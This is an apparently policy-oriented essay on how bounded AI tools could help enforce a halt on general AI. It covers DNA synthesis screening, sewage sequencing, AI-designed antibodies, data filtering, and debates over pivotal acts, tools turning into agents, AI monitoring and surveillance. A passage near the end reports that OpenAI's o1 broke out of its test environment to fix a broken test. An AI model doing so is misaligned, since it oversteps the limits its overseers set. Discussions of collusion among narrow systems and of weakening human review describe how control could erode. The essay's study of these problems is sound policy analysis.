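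The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) add that companies and governments should limit what they disclose so that an attacker can't easily tell which suppliers are lax.

Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it can undercut the others. This is why some suppliers are asking for binding rules. None of the governments in the table yet requires every supplier to screen.

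| Place | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Buyers with federal life-science funding must use certified suppliers; fully in force from October 2027 |
| European Union | Proposed law would cover all suppliers, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue; adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since 2024; ministers are considering a law |
| New Zealand | Bill with mandatory screening, stalled by a dispute over genetically modified organisms |
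| France | Controls on hazardous synthetic DNA, but no guidance on screening orders |
| China and India | No national screening policy, though large Chinese suppliers have joined the industry consortium |

Most of these entries come from *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* covers France, and The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports the British plans.

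The American policy dates from November 5, 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, certified suppliers must screen every order of 50 letters or more with software that NIST, a federal standards agency, has verified. They must also check their customers and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that approved software hasn't cleared. NIST will send test orders to see whether suppliers catch them, and a buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

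Privately funded buyers are exempt. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that they do 25% of American research on human pathogens. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports other objections from experts whom *Science* interviewed. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules don't cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can modify DNA without ordering it.

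A Senate bill, S. 3741, would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders. It could affect screening well beyond the United States, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep their American customers. Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. A leading actor at the head of a coalition could cover much of the rest by making screening a condition of membership.

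### Looking for outbreaks in sewage

DNA screening can't stop an attack with a natural pathogen, or one by a state that makes its own DNA. Endy considers secret state programmes a larger threat than flaws in screening software. In these cases, defenders need to detect the outbreak itself.

An ordinary laboratory test looks for one known germ. Metagenomic sequencing reads whatever genetic material a sample contains, so it can reveal a pathogen that nobody thought to test for. Technicians collect sewage, extract the DNA and RNA, and run them through a machine that sequences huge numbers of short fragments, called reads. Software sorts the reads by the organism they probably came from. Nearly all come from bacteria and other harmless material.

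If one read in ten million comes from the pathogen, a billion reads will include about 100 from it. Chance typically changes that count by about ten, so a doubling from one week to the next would be obvious. If only one read in a billion came from the pathogen, a billion reads would include one on average, and 37% of the time they would include none.

*Inferring the Sensitivity of Wastewater Metagenomic Sequencing for Early Detection of Viruses* (Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, 2025) estimates the share of sequencing reads that come from a given virus by combining four sewage studies with public health data on 11 viruses. When 1% of the local population catches COVID-19 in a week, the virus should account for between 0.38 and 240 of every billion reads, depending on the study. The table extends these figures to smaller outbreaks, assuming that the share of reads falls in proportion to infections.

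| New infections in a week | Reads per billion, most sensitive study | Reads per billion, least sensitive study |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the population | 240 | 0.38 |
| 0.1% | 24 | 0.04 |
| 0.01% | 2.4 | 0.004 |

The cost varies just as widely. Illumina, which makes most of the machines, launched its largest model at a price of about $2 per billion letters. If each read covers 300 letters, a billion reads cost about $600 in materials. When 1% of people are infected each week, getting 100 reads from the virus would cost about $250 with the most sensitive study's methods and $158,000 with the least sensitive study's. How a laboratory collects and prepares its samples therefore matters far more than any AI system that reads the results.

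Laboratories can enrich a sample by capturing the genetic material of chosen viruses before sequencing. Grimm and colleagues estimate that this would cut the yearly cost of detecting a virus like the one behind COVID-19 by a factor of 24 to 29. But enrichment helps only with viruses that resemble the chosen ones, so it loses part of the benefit of sequencing everything. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes another approach, in which designed proteins would capture a biological agent from a sample to make it easier to detect.

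In a city of a million people, 0.1% is 1,000 new infections in a week. If the disease quickly made people severely ill, doctors would probably notice it before the sewage laboratory did. Sequencing sewage is most useful when the first symptoms are mild or resemble a cold.

Recognising a known pathogen takes only ordinary software. To find an unknown one, software can look for sequences that become more common at a steady rate from week to week, or for reads that join material from unrelated organisms, which may be a sign of genetic engineering. Many harmless things in sewage also become more common as seasons or diets change, so epidemiologists have to examine each alarm and test patients.

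Narrow models can help sort the reads. METAGENE-1, released in January 2025, has 7 billion weights and was trained on more than 1.5 trillion letters of genetic material from sewage. It is good at picking out reads that come from human pathogens, and it has no other abilities that would worry anyone enforcing a halt. But training it took roughly 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, slightly more than the draft by Scher and colleagues allows without approval, so its successors would probably need an exception.

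In July 2026, the Cabinet Office's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) announced a new national approach to biosurveillance.

### Designing treatments faster

Once scientists have identified a biological threat, AI can shorten the search for a treatment. Most of the recent evidence concerns antibodies, proteins that attach to a pathogen or toxin and can stop it from working. Drug companies usually find antibodies by testing huge collections of them or by taking them from people who have recovered.

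In 2025 Chai Discovery reported that its model, Chai-2, had designed antibodies from scratch for 52 targets. The company made at most 20 designs for each target, and for half of the targets at least one design attached. Going from design to laboratory results took less than two weeks. Chai sells this technology, so it has a commercial interest in these results. An antibody that attaches to its target can also still fail as a drug.

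In *De novo designed proteins neutralize lethal snake venom toxins*, published the same year, Vázquez Torres and colleagues used a protein design model to make small proteins that block toxins from snake venom. The proteins protected mice from a lethal dose. Today's antivenoms come from the blood of immunised animals, so designed proteins could eventually be cheaper and more consistent, but nobody had yet tested them in people.

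Neither model is a general agent, but agents have also done this kind of work, most notably in the Virtual Lab (Swanson, Wu and colleagues, 2025). A language model led a team of other language models that chose the tools and wrote the workflow, with occasional guidance from a human researcher. The workflow produced 92 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against recent variants of the COVID-19 virus. Two of them attached to new variants better than the original nanobodies had.

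The agents' main contribution was planning the work. They wrote a workflow that used existing narrow models in a set order to propose changes to a nanobody, predict its structure and score the result. Anyone could now run that workflow without the agents, but people would have to plan each new one themselves, which might take days or weeks.

Those weeks are a small part of the total. Moderna settled the sequence of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved only two days. The first volunteer received a dose 63 days after the design was complete, and US regulators authorised the vaccine after 340 days.

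Antibodies leave more room for improvement. In 2020 Eli Lilly and AbCellera took about three months to get from a patient's blood sample to a first dose in a trial. Regulators authorised the drug about five months later, then withdrew the authorisation five months after that because new variants resisted it. Fast design would have helped most at that point, since developers could have started on a replacement as soon as the first resistant variant appeared, although they would still have had to test and manufacture it.

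Delays matter because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections doubled every week unchecked, 1,000 infections would grow to the number of people on Earth in about 23 weeks. Starting work on a treatment four weeks earlier would mean one-sixteenth as many infections when it arrived, but only if infections were still doubling every week at that point. A vaccine that takes 340 days would arrive too late unless masks, distancing and better ventilation slowed the outbreak.

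A leading actor could do much of the slow work before an attack by designing treatments for whole families of viruses, putting the best through early safety trials, and paying factories to stay ready. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, wants vaccines ready for authorisation within 100 days of a new threat. Gronvall argues for putting more resources into vaccine research and hospital preparedness, which help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate. None of this requires general agents, but governments would have to pay for factories that may stand idle for years.

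### Narrow models can help attackers too

The models that design treatments can also help design weapons, which complicates a halt that treats narrow systems as the safe alternative. A protein design model can't plan an attack, write a program or pursue a goal, but a skilled person could still misuse it. Zakaria and colleagues report that scientists have already used Evo, a family of genome models, to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Those viruses are harmless to people and may be useful as medicines.

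Limits on training compute would hardly affect such models. Epoch AI estimates that training AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a third of what Scher and colleagues would allow anyone to use without approval. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each letter, or about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP in total. Scher and colleagues' draft would forbid that run unless the developers obtained an exception, but Evo 2 is already public.

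Designing a pathogen's genetic sequence is only one step in a biological attack. An attacker also has to make the pathogen, keep it alive and spread it. A general model may be more dangerous than a narrow one because it can guide a beginner through many of these steps, while a narrow model mostly helps people who already have the skills. This supports treating general agents as the greater danger, but narrow biological models can still be dangerous, so the halt would need separate rules for them based on what they can do rather than on their generality or training compute.

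Few developers have adopted such rules voluntarily. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Homology Trap* (2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 1,196 biological AI models, of which 3.2% (about 38) had any documented safeguards.

### Leaving dangerous data out of training

The developers of Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data, a safeguard that doesn't depend on controlling who uses the model. In their tests, the resulting model was poor at predicting the sequences of those viruses and at generating their proteins.

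In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black, Hanke and colleagues tested how well this protection lasts, since anyone can download Evo 2 and train it further. They found that training it on some of the missing data restored part of the lost ability, including with viruses that weren't in the added data. The recovery was limited. On one test of predicting how a virus might escape immunity, the model scored 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect answers score 1. Nobody knows how much more a better-funded attempt would recover.

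Filtering training data has lasted better in language models. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights after removing text related to biological threats. The models did about as well as unfiltered ones on other subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material. But they could use the information when it was in the prompt, so filtering protects much less if a model can search the web.

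A halt would limit what filtering could achieve, because filtering has to happen before a model's main training run and a halt would prevent most new runs of that kind. General models already in use would keep what they had learned, and nobody could recall the open-weight ones. Regulators could still require filtering for new biological models, most of which are small enough to train during a halt.

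The screening classifiers that suppliers need are an exception, because they have to learn from examples of the functions they should detect. Abel and colleagues propose that only secure research institutions handle the most sensitive examples. Trusted suppliers would receive the finished classifier without the data, and everyone else would send sequences to an online service that returns a result. The institutions holding the classifiers would have to protect them from theft, as AI companies do with their most capable models.

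## Whether bounded systems are strong enough and stay bounded

Some critics object to the whole approach because they think that AI weak enough to be safe can't stop a determined rival, or that people won't keep it bounded for long. Others worry about what else a government would do with the tools.

### From the AI Nanny to AI Police

The idea of using limited AI to hold back more dangerous AI is older than today's language models. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, imagined a machine that would watch over humanity for up to 200 years while people worked out how to build superintelligence safely. It would be smarter than people, perhaps by as much as people are smarter than apes, and would have access to worldwide surveillance systems and control a huge number of robots. Its built-in goals would include blocking technologies that threatened its work and avoiding actions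 that a strong majority of people would oppose.

Goertzel thought halting technological progress was impractical, and expected ever smaller groups to become able to do ever more damage. He thought China and Russia would probably see an opportunity if the United States stopped developing AI. He admitted that installing the Nanny would take something like a world government. He also had no perfect answer to the danger that the Nanny might misinterpret its goals, and argued only that it might still be better than the alternatives.

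A halt would forbid the Nanny because it is a general agent. In *Narrow AI Nanny* (2018), Turchin looked for a way to get the same protection without general intelligence. His systems would get their power from large amounts of data and a state's resources. One of his precedents is the machine Alan Turing built in the Second World War to help break the German Enigma code. The machine did one narrow job and gave the Allies a huge advantage in information.

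Turchin thinks the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower could combine several such systems for tasks like code-breaking, cyberattacks and cheap drone production. Together they might give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to take over the world. The state would then set up "AI Police", a global surveillance system that identifies anyone doing forbidden AI research.

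He describes this as the logical plan for a hypothetical rational state but doesn't recommend it, because it means starting a war against the whole world. The state's advantage might last no more than a year, and the state would struggle to find out whether it had one. In 1947, for example, the Soviet Union made vague claims about knowing the secret of nuclear weapons, which left others unsure how far it had got. A state that overestimated its lead could start a world war. Some of the systems that won the war would also be useless afterwards, because an AI that can plan a nuclear war can't find a hidden laboratory.

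Turchin would prefer a United Nations committee for preventing global risks, but he thinks even a peaceful committee would need AI Police. So policing AI doesn't require conquering the world, and a halt needs only the policing. None of the bounded systems that researchers have tested for verification or defense comes close to giving a state a decisive advantage. If the United States and China enforced a halt together, they wouldn't need a decisive advantage for most purposes, because the two strongest rivals would have agreed to inspections. A leading state acting alone would be in a much worse position if another nuclear power refused.

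### Yudkowsky's argument about weak pivotal acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in 2022 that weak AI can't rescue a leader in that position. Because chips are widely available and algorithms keep improving, he expected about five other actors to be able to destroy the world with AI within two years of the first. Building only a safe, weak system wouldn't prevent this, so he argued that the leader would need to carry out a "pivotal act", a single action large enough to stop everyone else. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, which he doesn't advocate but uses to show roughly how powerful the act would have to be.

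In a weak pivotal act, an AI too weak to be dangerous would let people stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, which they can't already do without it. Yudkowsky thinks no such act exists. The leader's opponents are about as capable as the leader and don't want to be stopped. If people can't overcome them today, doing so would take an AI that can come up with things people can't, and he considers any such AI dangerous.

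His conclusion depends heavily on the third condition. Governments could begin much of a halt without any new AI, for example by counting and registering chips. If that and some simple classifiers were enough, the halt would not contradict Yudkowsky, because people could have done most of it already and lacked only the will. Scher and colleagues similarly believe their draft agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but say the political will does not yet exist.

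But the third condition treats every act as either possible or impossible without AI, and many acts are possible without it but too expensive. Formal verification was one example until AI made some proofs much cheaper. In Gan's model of a pause, cheaper monitoring makes the agreement last longer. Cheap bounded systems could therefore lead governments to accept a halt they would otherwise refuse to pay for. They would not help against a nuclear power that refuses a halt at any price, which is closer to the case Yudkowsky had in mind.

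### Dividing the work among institutions

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, agreed that humanity needs to change course but objected to a single actor forcing the change. An AI company that planned to destroy everyone's chips would frighten its rivals into racing harder. It would also have to hire people willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders, and its executives would have reason to fear these employees.

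Critch proposed a "pivotal process" instead, in which many institutions each do part of the work. In his example, the internet becomes far more secure, and a network of devices can send out electromagnetic pulses to disable equipment that runs rogue AI agents. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part under their own authority.

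Yudkowsky replied that the example sounds less frightening only because it is vague. Someone would still have to control the pulse devices, monitor every computer and decide what to do about countries that refused. This is a fair reply to that example, since dividing a coercive programme among ten institutions doesn't make it voluntary. It has less force against a halt that mostly involves keeping and checking records. A chip factory can log its output, a DNA supplier can screen its orders and a software company can patch its own code, and none of them has to be powerful enough to stop a rival state.

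The main weakness of a divided effort is that some institutions won't do their part. Suppose a halt depends on ten jobs, and each institution has a 90% chance of doing its job. If failures are independent, all ten jobs get done only 35% of the time. Having two institutions cover each job raises this to 90%. Real failures would overlap, because a recession or a change of government could affect many institutions at once. The assumed 90% chance for each institution is also generous, given that fewer than one in ten known DNA suppliers visibly screen their orders.

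### When defense comes too late

MIRI's researchers also doubt that better defenses could make up for increasingly dangerous AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) are pessimistic about "defensive acceleration", which means investing heavily in protective technology while AI development continues. Their reason is that some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use for attack than to defend against.

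Scher and colleagues add that it may eventually be possible to secure all critical computer systems, but AI that can attack them will probably exist before AI has finished securing them. Superintelligence might also make new weapons possible, such as advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation. They consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against.

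This is a strong argument against relying on defense while AI keeps improving. It is weaker against using defense to support a halt, because defenders would then mainly face the AI that existed when the halt began, and not weapons that only a superintelligence could invent.

While AI models keep improving, software flaws that they can't find one year become easy to find the next, so defenders never finish fixing them. If progress stops, defenders can use their best model to find and fix most of the flaws that an attacker with the same model is likely to find. Other flaws would remain, but the attacker would have the same trouble finding them.

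The threat would not stay completely fixed, though. Attackers could build better scaffolding around old models or train new ones in secret. Narrow biological models could also keep improving, since limits on training compute hardly affect them. Biological weapons are MIRI's example of an attack that is hard to defend against. Public health defenses would therefore have to keep improving too.

The halt's starting date also matters. If it began now and someone stole one of the unreleased models that worry staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, defenders with only public models could face an attacker with a stronger one. Efforts to harden hospitals and power grids could catch up with the threat only after the leading companies had secured or deleted their strongest models.

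### Why people turn tools into agents

A bounded system that is strong enough could still become an agent if its users later gave it more freedom. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case that users don't have to do this. The argument is part of his 2012 criticism of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, which appears in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. He pointed out that Google Maps calculates the best route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide. An agent would make the same calculation and then drive the car. If a program scores the options in one step and carries out the best one in another, programmers can replace the second step with one that shows the results to a person.

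People told Karnofsky that someone would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents, which is close to what a halt would try to provide. But he also accepted that a tool could gain some autonomy over time. For example, programmers might let it collect certain data without human review once the review had worked as intended for a while. He meant this as a careful process for one type of task, but a tool could also turn into an agent this way without anyone deciding to build one.

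The essayist Gwern explained in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) why the pressure grows. When one step in a process gets faster, the other steps account for more of the total time. If a person's decision takes up half the time, speeding up everything else cannot more than double the overall speed.

Suppose a model takes 54 minutes to find and repair a software flaw, and a programmer takes 6 minutes to approve the repair. Removing the programmer would make the process only 11% faster. If new chips let the model finish its part in 54 seconds, the programmer's approval would take up 87% of the total time, and removing the programmer would make the process 7.7 times as fast. The model could speed up like this during a halt, because specialised chips can run an old model much faster without making it any smarter.

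The programmer's approval may also become a weaker check over time. Gwern gives the example of chess games played by a person and a computer as a team. At first, strong players chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. As the programs improved, people contributed less, and by about 2007 many games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. A programmer who has approved a thousand correct repairs may likewise stop reading new ones carefully.

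An operator can test how well reviewers catch bad repairs by planting known bad ones in the queue. A reviewer who catches only half of all bad repairs would still have a 97% chance of catching at least one of five planted ones. Counting misses over several months would therefore measure the quality of the review better than checking whether a person had signed every form.

### Whether agents are also smarter

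Gwern argues that agents will be both more intelligent and faster than tools. An agent can choose which data to look at, how long to think and when to run another experiment. It can also act like a tool by taking no action, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

But many of his examples fit inside a fixed pipeline. A medical trial that stops early when the results are clear is adaptive, but the researchers write the stopping rule in advance. He also counts attention mechanisms, which let a neural network concentrate on part of its input, as a kind of action, but nearly every language model uses them, including those that only answer questions. His argument shows that choosing where to look is valuable, but not that the model has to make the choice. Ordinary code can, for example, run a quick check on every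 file and a thorough one on the hundred most suspicious.

Code can make a choice only if someone has anticipated it. In Anthropic's tests on logic flaws, the agent did no better than a method that would fit into a fixed pipeline, except when the model had to work out the rules for itself. Even then it led by three flaws out of 21, which could easily be chance.

*Tools want to become agents* describes another way a tool could end up with more freedom. A capable tool asked for the best plan within a budget should consider every available resource, including the AI itself. Since the AI is one of the most useful resources, the best plan may be to let it do the work. A power monitor that returns one score per window can't suggest this, but a general model could if an official asked it how to speed up inspections. The official might then act on the suggestion, even though the pipeline would not.

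*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that engineers can't simply decide to make their AI a docile tool, because training a model to solve harder problems also makes it behave more like an agent. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This is a good reason to deny a model the means to act rather than rely on training to keep it docile. In a fixed pipeline, a similar attempt would produce only text, unless the model found a flaw in the surrounding software.

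### Three replies to the drift argument

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects AI to develop into a large collection of services, each designed for a specific task, with some designed to create new services. If people can get everything they need from these services, they have much less reason to build a single agent with open-ended goals. He also thinks competition gives organisations little incentive to hand over strategic decisions to AI.

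Customers have since bought general agents in large numbers, so there is demand for autonomy. Drexler might answer that most of these agents still work on bounded tasks, which he counts as services. He concedes that there is no clear line between agents and other systems, that people could use advanced services to build dangerous agents, and that connected services could begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. If his argument is right, a government can expect weaker pressure toward agents than Gwern predicts, but it would still need to enforce the rules against them.

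Aguirre relies more on enforcement. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, he suggests that companies barred from building ever larger general models would turn to smaller, more specialised ones. He wants the US government to run something like an Apollo programme for trustworthy AI, which would develop security features for chips, mathematical proofs about AI systems, and verifiably secure software. Such a programme would supply several of the tools a halt needs. His answer to whether society can manage powerful tool AI is "a clear...maybe". He is more confident about systems roughly as capable as the best ones of early 2025, which today's models have surpassed.

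*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more technical reply, describing a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. It would propose theories that fit the evidence and then answer questions with probabilities. It would have no lasting goals, and its only action would be to give an answer. To keep its predictions from influencing events, people could ask it what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

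The Scientist AI could be used to check an agent's proposed actions. Suppose two explanations of the evidence are equally likely, and a proposed action has a 4% chance of causing serious harm under one and no chance under the other. The Scientist AI would average over both and estimate a 2% risk, and software could block the action if the limit were 1%. An ordinarily trained network might use only the explanation under which the action is harmless, and approve the action.

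Bengio and colleagues accept that agency comes in degrees and could return if someone modified the system or if it emerged during training. A halt raises a more immediate problem, because a broad Scientist AI would be a new and very capable general model, trained with methods that researchers have tried only on small problems. The draft by Scher and colleagues would not allow developers to train one during the halt, so they would have to finish it beforehand, get an exception, or build narrow versions.

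Bengio and colleagues also suggest that developers could restrict existing AI systems to one field, a short list of actions or short-term plans, but they warn that several narrow systems might still collude. An operator could reduce that risk by preventing the systems from exchanging messages. This is easy for a power monitor and a DNA classifier, but harder for models that pass software patches to one another.

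Removing the human helps much more in some jobs during a halt than in others. An inspector who has months to detect a forbidden training run loses almost nothing by taking an hour to look at an alarm. Someone defending a hospital's network against an agent may have only minutes, and will be tempted to let the software respond by itself. If governments can't keep every tool bounded, they should expect the first exceptions in cyber defense. They could prepare by limiting automatic responses to simple, reversible ones, such as disconnecting a machine.

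### Removing a skill from a general model

Developers could also try to make the model itself narrower, so that it would do less harm if someone turned the pipeline into an agent. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

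Filtering doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the filtered model still scored 81%, while the previous version of Kimi had scored only 33%. The improvements between the two versions added far more hacking ability than the filtering removed.

Yudkowsky predicted roughly this in 2022, when he wrote that nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones. Finding a flaw in a program takes mostly the same skills as writing and debugging one. Filtering worked better in the biology tests by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, perhaps because dangerous biology depends more on specific facts that a model can't work out from the rest of its training.

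Filtering is not a reliable way to keep software-security models harmless during a halt, because it would remove skills the models need to protect software. The limits have to come from the surrounding code and from whoever guards the weights.

Under a capability freeze, turning a pipeline into an agent would usually be legal, so the people responsible for each tool would have to set and enforce their own limits. Under agent withdrawal, inspectors would have to read the code that decides which of the model's replies the computer acts on.

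### What else a government could do with the tools

A tool can stay bounded and still be dangerous in the hands of the government that runs it. Turchin says his AI Police would do what intelligence agencies do now, but without blind spots. He describes how New Orleans used Palantir software for "predictive policing", picking out possible offenders from their social network activity and watching them more closely. He also warns that people inside a corrupt government could use its AI for their own profit.

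The tools of a halt vary widely in how much they could reveal about ordinary people.

| Tool | What it examines | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Power monitor on a chip | Whether the chip is doing a declared kind of work | Learning a company's working patterns |
| Search for hidden data centers | Electricity use, satellite images, company records | Putting pressure on businesses the government dislikes |
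| Inspection of research | Code, papers, interviews with scientists | Stealing ideas, punishing critics |
| Screening of requests to AI models | What people ask an AI | Mass surveillance of political opinions |

The first tool monitors machines, while the last could monitor nearly everyone who uses AI. A halt that tracks chips closely needs less surveillance of people. This would change if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it worked. They therefore argue for restricting AI research, which would mean closely supervising perhaps tens of thousands of researchers to avoid supervising billions of computer owners.

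Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse an agreement that centralises chips, monitors training and tracks researchers. They consider the alternative far worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. Barnett and Scher likewise rate the risk of a lasting bad regime as medium under a halt and high under a US government project to race ahead. These are judgments that compare a halt only with other ways of handling AI, and they don't settle how much surveillance a halt should include.

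The draft discusses three safeguards against the problem: joint control by several countries, narrowly defined powers and transparency. Each has a weakness. Under joint control, the United States and China would watch each other's chips, but neither would have much reason to object if the other used the same software against its own citizens. Legislators can widen narrowly defined powers after an emergency, and several emergencies would probably occur during a halt that lasts for decades. Transparency lets the public notice abuse, but publishing exactly how a detector works also helps people evade it.

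A time limit could help. Goertzel wanted his Nanny to give up power within 200 years, and legislators could make surveillance powers expire every few years unless they voted to renew them. But a government that had used those powers to weaken its opponents might win the vote easily, so independent courts would also need to be able to revoke the powers.

Aguirre's proposals deal mostly with the power that comes from owning AI. He suggests publicly owned AI developers, payments to the people whose data trained the models, and personal AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first. Public funds could also own shares in AI companies and pay dividends to citizens. He expects resistance from the companies and institutions that already hold power. These measures would spread AI's profits more widely, but they would not stop a security agency from reading people's requests.

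A government could also limit abuse by choosing narrow tools. A model trained only on power traces can't be used to read anyone's messages. A fixed pipeline around a general model is much easier to misuse, because someone can point it at private letters by changing the prompt and the input files. This is a reason to prefer a narrow system wherever it does the job nearly as well.

For work that needs a general model, such as reading code, outside inspectors could require proof from the hardware that it was running the approved prompt on approved files. This would protect only data that stayed inside the approved machine, because an agency that had copied the files could run any model on them elsewhere.
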